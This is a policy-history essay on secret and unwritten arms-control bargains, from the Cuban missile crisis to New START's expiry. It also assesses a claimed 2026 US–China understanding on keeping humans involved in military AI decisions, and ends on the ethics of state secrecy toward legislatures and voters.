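On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, which would have different effects if applied.

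| Invented case | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | "No major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile automatically | Forbidden, unless switching the system on counts as involvement | Allowed, unless shooting down a missile is "major" | Allowed, because nobody is launching an operation |
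| A general orders an offensive, and software then picks each target | Needs a human for every target | Depends on whether each strike is "major" | Allowed |
| An officer has ten seconds to approve a strike that software recommends | Allowed, if a hurried approval counts | Allowed, if the officer could really refuse | Allowed, if a hurried approval counts |

Neither government has said what makes an action "major". The test could be the number of troops, the expected deaths, the type of weapon or the risk of a wider war. A single drone that killed a senior commander would be a minor action if judged by troop numbers but a major one if judged by the risk of a wider war.

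"Involved" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean approving each action, watching with the power to stop it, or writing the rules beforehand. A commander who set a drone's targeting rules last week is arguably involved in every strike it makes today. The 2024 statement required human "control", a stronger word, over one identifiable decision. Bessent's version covers far more military activity but requires a lesser human role.

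Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act faster than an enemy. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves everything the software proposes would satisfy Bessent's wording but add very little safety.

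### The missing confirmation

The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's proposal, not as something the two leaders agreed.

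The phrase was not new either, since Wang Yi had said on 23 October that China and the United States should keep AI's development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim but do not confirm it. By late November, Beijing did not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim.

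The American record is also thin. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and the White House had not yet issued its own account of the meeting when Bessent spoke. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not reply to questions from The Epoch Times before publication. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks are evidence that the leaders discussed AI, but they contain nothing specific about weapons.

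Both leaders put other commitments in writing on the same trip. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that they and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They could have issued a similar statement on military AI, though adding it to that declaration would have required Russia's consent. It is not known whether either side proposed one.

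Bessent was well placed to know what the two governments had discussed. Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he had set up the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. But he does not run the armed forces, and he was presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The public record does not show whether Xi made a promise about military operations or repeated China's general position on human control, which Bessent then applied to war.

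### A public claim without a shared text

If Bessent's account is right, this is an unwritten understanding that one party has announced. Nothing made public so far points to a hidden term, so the evidence does not support calling it a covert bargain. The lack of a text does not suggest a secret one, because it could just as easily mean that the leaders agreed on a sentence in conversation and assigned no one to work out the details.

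In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow both understood the promise about Turkey and kept it secret. In 2026, by contrast, one government has publicized a promise, and outsiders cannot tell whether the other understands it the same way.

Publicity should in theory make the promise more binding on Trump, but Snyder and Borghard's finding about vague threats suggests the effect will be small, because voters would first have to agree that he had broken the promise. Xi risks even less at home, since his government has not told its citizens that he promised anything about military operations.

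### What Congress and allies can check

A legislature that knows about a claimed promise can at least ask about it. Committees can question Bessent and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, request any notes of the meeting and find out whether anyone has sent new instructions to the armed forces. They could start with the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Congress could ask whether the command's rules require a human to approve an attack, and whether the Shenzhen meeting changed those rules.

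Congress has no agreed text against which to check the answers, including any claim by the administration that its existing rules already comply. The law on reporting non-binding instruments may not help, because it might not cover a spoken political commitment. American legislators also cannot question Chinese officers about how they interpret what Xi said.

Congress could instead write its own definition into American law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, proposed two bills, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. According to Frudd, the bills aim to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, and neither has passed. Such a law would bind American forces regardless of what Xi had agreed to, but it would place no new obligation on China.

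An American ally can ask Washington whether the understanding limits automatic defences that it operates with the United States, and joint planning would show it how American officers intend to use AI, but it has no similar access to Chinese headquarters. Its satellites could record a missile launch but would not show whether a person had chosen the target, approved it in ten seconds or learned of it afterwards. Verifying limits on AI requires other methods, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced any for this understanding.

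### Reactions up to December 2026

VOA's report on the Shenzhen understanding quotes one member of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the risk of losing control of AI, so her remark is not evidence of what Congress thinks of the understanding.

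Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. Bessent had made a similar point to CNBC, arguing that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. By Bessent's account, the understanding limits how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build more capable systems.

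There is little public record of the dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not report that a session took place. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

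## When hidden bargains held, and when they did not

The five cases differ in how many people knew, how each side checked the other and how long the terms stayed hidden.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Israel, 1969 | SALT I, 1972 | Iran, 2015 | Military AI, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trade | Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey | No Israeli tests or announcement, for an end to American pressure | A definition of "modern" submarine missiles; an American assurance not to use an allowance of 54 | Nuclear limits for sanctions relief, with confidential papers on past work, later plans and exemptions | Human control over nuclear use; on the American account, human involvement in major operations |
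| Who did not know | Congress, allies, voters, most officials | Congress, voters, most officials | Congress, voters | Voters, and Congress in part | No audience on purpose, but the 2026 claim has no known text |
| How many knew | Nine Americans; Soviet number unknown | A few on each side at first | Unknown | Officials of eight parties and the IAEA, though only Iran and the IAEA held some final texts | Unknown |
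| Means of checking | American aircraft and ships; Soviet observation of a public removal | Test-detecting satellites; American conduct towards Israel | Satellites on both sides | IAEA inspectors; sanctions relief was public | None announced |
| Time hidden | 26 years, with partial leaks from 1969 | 29 years, and still unconfirmed by either government | Two years | Five weeks to about a year | Not hidden |
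| Outcome | Kept | Probably kept, unless Israel tested in 1979 | Kept | Iran complied until 2019; Washington left in 2018 | Too early to tell |

Nobody has shown that any of the hidden promises failed. The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and did not replace its Titan missiles with submarine-launched ones while the Interim Agreement was in force. Israel has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons. The Iran deal did collapse, but over its public terms.

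If a bargain in the table held without a condition, that condition was not necessary. The table contains no clearly broken hidden promise for comparison, so it cannot show what makes such promises hold.

### Six conditions

A hidden bargain is more likely to hold if the other side can see from outside whatever is being limited. Moscow could watch the Jupiter missiles being removed, and American satellites could count Soviet missile submarines once they left the construction halls and whenever they were in port. Nobody could count Israel's warheads, and Washington settled for a promise about tests and announcements, which it had some hope of detecting. Iran's case suggests that arms limits in general do not require outside visibility. Its centrifuges ran indoors, yet it kept to the limits for more than three years with inspectors in the buildings. But the inspectors could be there because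 the limits were public, so outside visibility still seems to matter for hidden terms. The 2026 understanding on military AI does not meet this condition at all.

A promise to act once is easier to keep than a permanent one, but Israel's understanding with the United States has lasted 57 years, perhaps because keeping it mostly means repeating an old answer. A new Israeli minister can follow the public formula about not introducing nuclear weapons without knowing what Nixon and Meir said to each other. The SALT assurance also ran for years, but it is weak evidence that long-term promises can hold, because the United States had no new submarine ready.

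Secret bargains have held even when many people had to carry them out. Air force crews, two allied governments and much of the NATO bureaucracy helped to remove the Jupiters, and almost none of them knew why. Israel's side of its bargain depends on the discretion of its whole nuclear workforce. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel jailed him, but neither Israel nor the United States changed its public position. The number of people who know that there was an exchange may matter more than the number who carry it out. But limiting knowledge of the SALT terms to a small circle did not protect them for long once a senator with his own staff and hearings began comparing texts.

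Only the Cuban bargain needed an elaborate cover story, because 45 missiles were leaving two countries and someone was bound to ask why. The Israeli and SALT cases count against the idea that a hidden bargain must have a cover story to hold. Washington and Jerusalem decline to comment, and in 1972 there was no visible event to explain. The IAEA openly said that it was keeping Iranian papers confidential and explained why. A government needs a cover story for visible actions, but can often do without one when it has promised not to act.

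Israel and the United States both want silence, and their understanding has lasted longest. But the Cuba bargain suggests that both sides don't have to want silence for a secret to hold. Khrushchev wanted the trade in writing and had much to gain by announcing it, but if he had, the United States would not have removed its missiles from Turkey. Nor is a shared wish for silence enough to keep terms hidden. In the Iran and SALT cases, both sides were content to say nothing, but diplomats, a think tank and Senator Jackson revealed the terms. In Shenzhen, the American side spoke and the Chinese side did not, so outsiders are still unsure whether there was a promise.

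Surviving a change of leader is partly a measure of a bargain's success, so it would be circular to treat it as a cause. It is more useful to ask whether the promise depends on one person's word. The Israeli understanding has lasted through nine presidents since Nixon, reportedly with the help of signed letters. The Cuban promise did not have to survive a change of leader, because the last missile came down while Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in office. This is evidence that a promise can depend on its makers' word and still be kept. The Iran deal's main text was public and Congress had reviewed it, but that did not stop a later president from abandoning it.

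The covert promises required little sacrifice, and this simpler explanation fits the bargains at least as well as any of these conditions. The Jupiters were obsolete. The United States could not have used its extra submarine allowance before 1977, and Israel could build simple bombs without testing them. When American officials privately made a more demanding request, that Israel not possess nuclear weapons at all, Israel refused. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a secret promise can stop a state from doing something it badly wants to do.

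### Public promises without a treaty, 1991

The parallel cuts of 1991 involved far more weapons than any of the hidden bargains, and Presidents Bush and Gorbachev both announced their terms on television. The cuts mainly covered tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. On 27 September Bush said that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He promised to do this whatever Moscow did, and invited Gorbachev to follow.

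Gorbachev answered on 5 October by pledging to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval tactical weapons into storage. After the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin took over these commitments and added others in January 1992. He said Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air-launched ones and half of the nuclear warheads for its air defence missiles.

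Both governments prepared their announcements in small groups. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes a Soviet team drawn from the defence and foreign ministries, and cites Susan Koch's account that the American side excluded the State Department until the last moment. Working this way gave the presidents some of the speed of a back channel without hiding any terms.

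The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016). About 2,100 of the weapons destroyed were artillery shells and short-range missiles. The START treaty of July 1991 accounts for some of the fall, but the Union attributes most of it to the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) finds no other cut in American nuclear history as large and as fast. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American arms control group, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service.

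Taking a weapon out of service did not always mean destroying it. Civilian Pentagon officials insisted on keeping many of the navy's nuclear cruise missile warheads in storage, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010.

Because the pledges were made in speeches, they never specified exactly which weapons they covered or what counted as eliminating one. They also came with no inspections, so American officials had to judge Russian compliance from their own intelligence.

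American doubts grew in the 2000s. In 2004 and 2006, a State Department official publicly questioned Russia's record, and in 2005 a Russian general told the Americans that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all its pledges. In 2020 the United States concluded that Russia was not keeping all of them. Its main complaint was that Russian ground forces still had short-range missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, although Moscow had promised to eliminate the warheads for such missiles.

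Russia rejected this. According to the Arms Control Association, its defence ministry had earlier claimed to have met the obligations. In 2018 its foreign ministry said that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and moved the rest to central storage. The American position has not been consistent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a later State Department report that found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding, and it suggests that vague pledges leave a lot of room for verdicts to change.

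American estimates still put Russia's tactical arsenal at up to 2,000 warheads. In March 2026, Hans Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists put it at about 1,794 in an annual survey, which Topwar republished in Russian as *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*.

If the American complaint of 2020 is right, Russia kept the pledges until some of them no longer served its interests. In 1991 Moscow worried about losing control of scattered warheads, so it had its own reasons to pull them back. By 2008 the chief of its general staff described tactical nuclear weapons as a restraint on NATO's conventional forces in Europe. Because the pledges were public, Washington could complain openly, but this achieved little. The two governments have held no substantive talks on the subject since the mid-2000s.

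### Libya: secret talks and a public surrender

Libya negotiated its disarmament in secret but carried it out in public. In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi's government approached British intelligence. Libyan, British and American officials met privately for nine months. That October, the Western governments had a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, which made the nuclear programme much harder to deny. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors.

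The removals began within weeks. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, including centrifuge parts, uranium hexafluoride and missile guidance sets. In March a ship carried about 1,000 tonnes more, including Scud-C missiles. Highly enriched uranium fuel for a research reactor went back to Russia.

Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs while international inspectors watched. It also declared roughly 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard, a liquid that blisters skin and lungs. About half of the mustard had been destroyed when work stopped in February 2011.

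An uprising overthrew Gaddafi later that year, and the new authorities reported chemical weapons that he had never declared. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed the find, which included several hundred artillery shells filled with sulfur mustard. No comparable hidden nuclear programme came to light.

An open agreement with inspectors removed far more than any covert bargain could have confirmed, but it still missed some weapons for seven years. This was partly because a few hundred shells fit in a desert depot, whereas an enrichment programme needs thousands of machines and foreign suppliers, several of whom were by then talking to investigators. Inspectors can verify that a state has destroyed what it declared much more easily than they can prove that it declared everything.

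Libya's case is also evidence of what a rival can expect in return for disarming. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped the rebels who killed Gaddafi. North Korea's government said publicly that disarmament had left Libya open to attack. Other governments could draw that conclusion because they knew the terms and the outcome, and fewer of them would have learned to be wary if the bargain had been secret.

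### New START after February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. According to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The two sides inspected each other's bases and, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime.

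Much of this had stopped before the treaty ended. Inspections halted during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine but said it would stay within the limits. For the treaty's last three years, Washington relied largely on that statement and its own intelligence.

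In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's central limits for another year. Trump called it a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired without a formal American answer. Trump said instead that he wanted a new and better treaty.

On the day New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to a deal to keep observing the treaty's limits. Despite the headline, two of the article's sources said that both presidents still had to approve the draft. The reported plan would have lasted at least six months.

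Neither government confirmed such a deal. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, acknowledged that the two sides had discussed the subject and would take "responsible positions". But he found it "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", Fortune (2026) reported. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said "I know of no such agreement" when asked on 17 February whether the two countries were quietly keeping to the limits, according to RFE/RL.

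Denials of secret arms-control deals are weak evidence, as Rusk's testimony about the Jupiters shows. But here Moscow had publicly asked for an informal arrangement and had no obvious reason to hide one. Most likely, the negotiators drafted something in Abu Dhabi and the presidents never adopted it.

That left a conditional Russian promise. On 11 February Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and added that Washington seemed in no hurry to exceed them. The United States made no matching promise. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the country kept spare nuclear capacity that it could use if the president ordered, and called Russia's larger tactical arsenal an "intolerable disadvantage".

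Relations had not improved by the summer. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's lapse on American readiness to use that spare capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in August, six months after the treaty expired, that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

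When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement would not force any country to comply.

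Outsiders cannot tell from public figures whether Russia has kept its word. Kristensen's team estimated in March that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, but this total is not directly comparable with the treaty limit of 1,550. It includes about 200 weapons at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The other 1,596 are on missiles. That is only 3% above the limit, and it depends on the team's estimate of how many warheads each missile carries, which satellites cannot see. Inspectors used to check this by looking at selected missiles. Launchers are still fairly easy to count from space, but a state could add warheads to its existing missiles without building a new silo or submarine.

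This is the loosest form of parallel restraint. Russia has announced a conditional limit, and the United States has neither accepted nor rejected it. Russia gives up little as long as the United States also holds back, and either government can end the arrangement without breaking an agreement.

### What is missing from the record

Historians can study only the secret bargains that someone exposed, so they miss any that both governments kept and never disclosed. They may also miss broken bargains, because the wronged government could not complain without admitting that it had lied. It is unclear whether kept or broken bargains are missed more often.

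The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the result. Let s be the share of all covert bargains that the parties keep, a the chance that a kept one becomes known, and b the chance that a broken one does. The share of known bargains that were kept is then

sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

Suppose governments keep half of their covert bargains. Broken bargains might usually become known because the injured side talks, or retaliates and draws attention. If the chance of becoming known is 0.8 for broken bargains (b) and only 0.2 for kept ones (a), then 20% of known bargains will have been kept. If governments instead hide their failures while proud participants describe their successes in memoirs, a might be 0.8 and b 0.2, and the figure would be 80%. The true rate is the same in both cases, and no one has measured a or b.

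The cases are also too few to show how often hidden bargains hold. The hidden promises of 1962, 1969 and 1972 can be counted as three successes out of three, leaving aside the Iranian papers, which mostly set out procedures and permissions. But if the true success rate were 37%, a random sample of three would still be all successes about one time in twenty. And these three are far from a random sample. Scholars know them well because they involved the United States, where archives open, senators investigate and retired officials write books.

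Failed talks leave a different gap in the record. Missing them distorts estimates of how often secret approaches produce a bargain, though not of how often governments keep the bargains they make. Two governments that meet quietly and agree on nothing have little reason to tell anyone. The Abu Dhabi discussions are public only because people who knew of them spoke to a reporter. American and Chinese officials also met quietly in 2026 to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association. If a leak ends a draft deal before the leaders approve it, the episode will look like an ordinary diplomatic failure rather than a consequence of secrecy.

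A government therefore cannot use the known cases to calculate how likely a new secret bargain is to hold. But one clear case is enough to show that something is possible. Cuba shows that officials can carry out a hidden promise through thousands of people who do not know about it, and Israel shows that an unwritten understanding can last for decades. Neither case shows how often similar attempts failed.

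The gaps in the record are probably worst for recent bargains and for closed governments. The record of October 1962 is unusually full because Kennedy taped his meetings and Moscow later released Dobrynin's cables. China has released no comparable records of its dealings with Washington since 2024.

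## The case for and against hiding a bargain from voters and legislators

A hidden bargain can hold even if the government was not entitled to hide it. People who call a secret bargain illegitimate may mean that it broke the law, that the public would not accept it, or that it was morally wrong, and a bargain can pass one of these tests and fail another. The SALT clarification of July 1972 did not break the Case-Zablocki Act, which became law a month later, but legislators could still fairly complain that they had voted without seeing it. The IAEA had a respectable reason for keeping the Parchin arrangement confidential, yet a majority of the House thought that withholding it from Congress broke the Iran Review Act. Americans might well have forgiven Kennedy for trading away the Jupiters to avoid a war, but that would not have shown that he had treated Turkey fairly.

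It also matters whether officials kept silent or lied, because a false denial gives voters and legislators wrong information and a reason to stop asking.

### Kant's test and Bentham's objection

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the general rule on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is hypothetical, so an official need not announce anything, but the rule behind the action must be one that could be public. A rule that passes the test may still be wrong for other reasons.

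A government that denies any deal with a rival that would upset an ally has to keep this rule secret, because an ally that knew the rule would stop believing the denials. A government that refuses to comment on any confidential talks, whether or not there are any, can announce its rule and still follow it. The encyclopedia discusses a similar practice, in which American agencies refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, and finds no reason why it should fail Kant's test, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and someone checks how officials use them.

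A well-known weakness of the test is that its result depends on how generally one states the rule. The police can announce that they carry out raids, but not the date of a particular raid. Even deception may pass if an official describes it vaguely enough, for instance as letting people hold a false belief when this serves a legitimate goal.

It is also unclear why a rule that defeats itself must be unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if the people who would frustrate the plan have good moral grounds for doing so. This distinction is useful for covert bargains because the people they are hidden from have different claims. Turkey had good grounds to object to a trade involving its defences that it had not been consulted about. A voter who would have opposed any concession to Moscow, even to prevent a nuclear war, had weaker grounds. On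 Luban's reading, the secret was therefore harder to justify to Ankara than to American hawks, though it also deceived Americans who would have approved of the trade.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took almost the opposite view from Kant. He thought that some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, because open approval would encourage others to copy them. A rare lie might do good, but if people generally accepted such lies, their dislike of lying would fade. He concluded that the doctrine itself should be kept fairly secret. His argument is probably the best philosophical defence of a single false denial in a nuclear crisis. But it leaves officials as the only judges of when to lie, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are lying to protect the country or their own careers.

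Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, was more concerned with how governments work from day to day. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* quotes his view that secrecy "ought never to be the system of a regular government". But he supported some forms of secrecy, such as secret ballots where open voting would expose voters to pressure from private interests.

Citizens cannot correct a bad bargain if they never learn of it. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, explains how secrecy weakens their usual means of control. At an election, neither voters nor the opposition can judge what the government has kept secret. Between elections, public opinion depends on what officials choose to release. He cites a study of fifty years of American polling, which concluded that central control of information about foreign affairs had let successive administrations lead public opinion instead of following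 it. In public debate, officials can also defend a decision by citing evidence they say they cannot show.

### Thompson's reply, applied to one denial

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, replied that openness and secrecy can both serve democracy. Citizens may want policies that, if public, "could not be carried out as effectively or at all". According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), he set two conditions. The secrecy must be necessary, and it must come with "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that a government may hide a policy's content but must answer publicly for its decision to hide it.

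Thompson and Amy Gutmann spelled this out in an earlier book, which Sagar quotes. Officials may conceal the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are concealing details. Citizens should be able to debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons could hide their locations, but it would need public approval to have them.

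To see what this means in practice, suppose that a senator asks a minister at a public hearing whether the removal of missiles from an ally's territory was part of a deal with a rival, and that it was. The minister could:

- decline to answer in public and offer to answer in a closed session;
- say truthfully that the government rejected the rival's public demand, and leave out the private promise;
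- say that there was no connection.

Thompson's second condition allows the first answer, because the senator learns that there may be something to pursue and the committee can decide whether to insist. It rules out the third, because a committee cannot review a decision to keep a secret if its members do not know that the secret exists. Rusk's testimony about the Jupiters in January 1963 was of this third kind. The second answer contains no false statement, but the condition also rules it out if the minister means it to hide the secret's existence.

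A defender of Rusk could say that declining to answer would have given the secret away. If officials deny false reports of deals and refuse to discuss only real ones, a refusal reveals that a deal exists. A government can avoid this by refusing every time, starting before it has anything to hide, as Washington does with questions about Israel's weapons. Rusk could not rely on such a policy because the administration had already denied a trade. The missiles were also still in Turkey, so a refusal might have endangered a promise that had helped to end the crisis. This is a serious excuse for what he said in January, but it became much weaker once the last missile came down in April. The men who knew the truth still did not correct the record for another quarter of a century.

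Sagar doubts that Thompson and Gutmann's version can restrain a determined government. Explaining why something is secret may reveal too much, and the executive decides when it would. He points out that American officials had for decades refused to disclose even general information about the intelligence budget, although the constitution requires a public account of spending. In 2005 a judge held that the law left the decision whether to disclose it to the director of central intelligence.

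Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, rejects the idea that necessity gives a government the authority to keep a secret. One of her examples is Poland's refusal to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory between 2002 and 2004. According to the Blog of the APA (2026), Polish leaders regarded the American alliance as protection against Russia and helping to keep the secret as a security measure. Mokrosinska argues that people cannot authorise what they do not know about, and that secrecy prevents them from debating whether the supposed necessity is real. She allows that a secret outside a government's democratic authority may still be "vindicated". That seems to fit the Jupiter trade. Kennedy may have been right to make it, but this did not give his officials authority to mislead Congress.

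*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests a firmer basis for some secrets. When a democratic legislature passes a freedom of information law, it decides both what citizens may see and what officials may withhold. This argument supports a classified annex provided for by statute more than an assurance that officials hid from the legislature altogether.

### Deeks's qualified defence

Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, examined known secret commitments, mainly American ones. By her count, the United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year and probably many more political ones. The known commitments concern intelligence, military cooperation, nuclear weapons, limits on how a buyer may use conventional weapons, and economic matters. Deeks found most of their purposes consistent with the UN Charter. They tended to support self-defence,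 reduce the chance of armed conflict, or promote human rights and other international law. In July 2017, for instance, the United States and Russia secretly agreed to keep Iranian-backed fighters out of certain parts of Syria.

She also considers several motives for secrecy reasonable. A published agreement to share intelligence might reveal how the parties collect it, two nuclear powers may discuss their weapons frankly only in private, and a partner may want to avoid looking weak. She is more troubled when governments hide a commitment because their own publics would probably oppose it or because its legality is doubtful. Kennedy had both kinds of motive for hiding the Jupiter assurance, since he was protecting Turkish pride and his own standing with voters.

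Deeks's sample has serious limits, several of which she raises herself. The worst agreements may never have been found. Governments may also avoid planning something illegal with a foreign partner who could leak the plan or back out, so the sample's clean record may reflect caution more than respect for law. In a review for Jotwell, Sam Halabi notes that Deeks applied the UN Charter as the United States has generally interpreted it, which is a lenient standard for American agreements.

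Deeks also lists a likely example of a secret commitment that one side broke, which none of the five cases includes. In 2013 and 2014 Qatar secretly promised its Gulf neighbours to limit its help to hostile groups in their countries. It did not comply, and Deeks suggests this may have contributed to its later dispute with them.

More importantly for voters, the Charter governs how states treat each other, so a president could honour every article of it while deceiving his own legislature. The Jupiter trade reduced the risk of war and would easily meet the Charter's requirements. Deeks's evidence therefore weakens the suspicion that governments keep agreements secret mainly to break international law, but it does not settle what citizens are entitled to know.

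She accepts that secret commitments create a problem for democracy, but she thinks existing features of the American system may reduce the risk of abuse and that all states could develop procedural protections. Government lawyers may provide some restraint, because they often help draft these texts and have a professional habit of obeying the law. But a lawyer inside the executive can only advise the minister, so legislators need different protections.

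### Do voters punish secrecy or failure?

Myrick tested whether Americans object to secrecy itself. In November 2018 she ran three online experiments, each with about 1,000 adults. Respondents read about two invented foreign crises. The US government intervened openly in one and in complete secrecy in the other. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, learned whether the operation had succeeded, and then rated their approval again.

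| Version of secrecy | Effect on approval before the result | Effect after the result | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret operation | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Secret military operation, which some respondents read that over 80% of the public opposed | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secret operation, though experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the result | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

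In the first experiment, a secret success scored about 4.2 on average and an open failure about 3.2. Hearing the result last might have made respondents give it too much weight, so Myrick repeated the experiment with another 1,000 people who received all the information at once. Secrecy mattered even less to them. The third experiment suggests that people are less forgiving when secrecy serves no purpose, although success still mattered about twice as much as secrecy.

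These experiments concerned covert operations. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) is closer to arms control because it reports a survey experiment on security and economic agreements. Americans generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more tolerant when the government said that secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when it wanted to avoid criticism at home. This is a problem for leaders who hide concessions, because they often do so mainly to avoid such criticism.

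*Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports that Germans in a survey experiment on trade and environmental agreements were almost 16% less likely to approve of an otherwise identical agreement if the negotiations had not been transparent. This is compatible with Myrick's results, since secrecy can reduce support even if failure reduces it more. Respondents may also see less need for secrecy over trade than over weapons.

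Governments can also reveal part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that comments from unnamed officials can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is working. A leader may therefore gain from a selective leak while avoiding the questions that full disclosure would bring.

None of this shows what happens when a bargain comes to light decades later. Myrick's respondents learned about the secrecy and the result within minutes, and they were judging invented events, as in the audience-cost experiments. After 26 years, the leader may be dead and people may take the success for granted. The revelation may then damage the government's credibility or an ally's trust, which approval ratings don't measure.

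The studies also do not measure the damage done by lying. Myrick regards secrecy without any advantage as deliberate deception, but in that scenario the government only withheld information, and nobody gave a legislature a false answer. The 3 extra points of damage for deception in the earlier worked example are therefore still an assumption.

### Who gets a chance to object

The usual arrangements for keeping a term secret differ in who learns it and when. A government can keep the term from the public but let someone outside the executive object to it, or it can delay publication until a fixed date or a vote.

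| Arrangement | Who learns the term | Who can object | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | A few selected legislators | Those legislators, in private | Officials leave things out, and members cannot consult colleagues |
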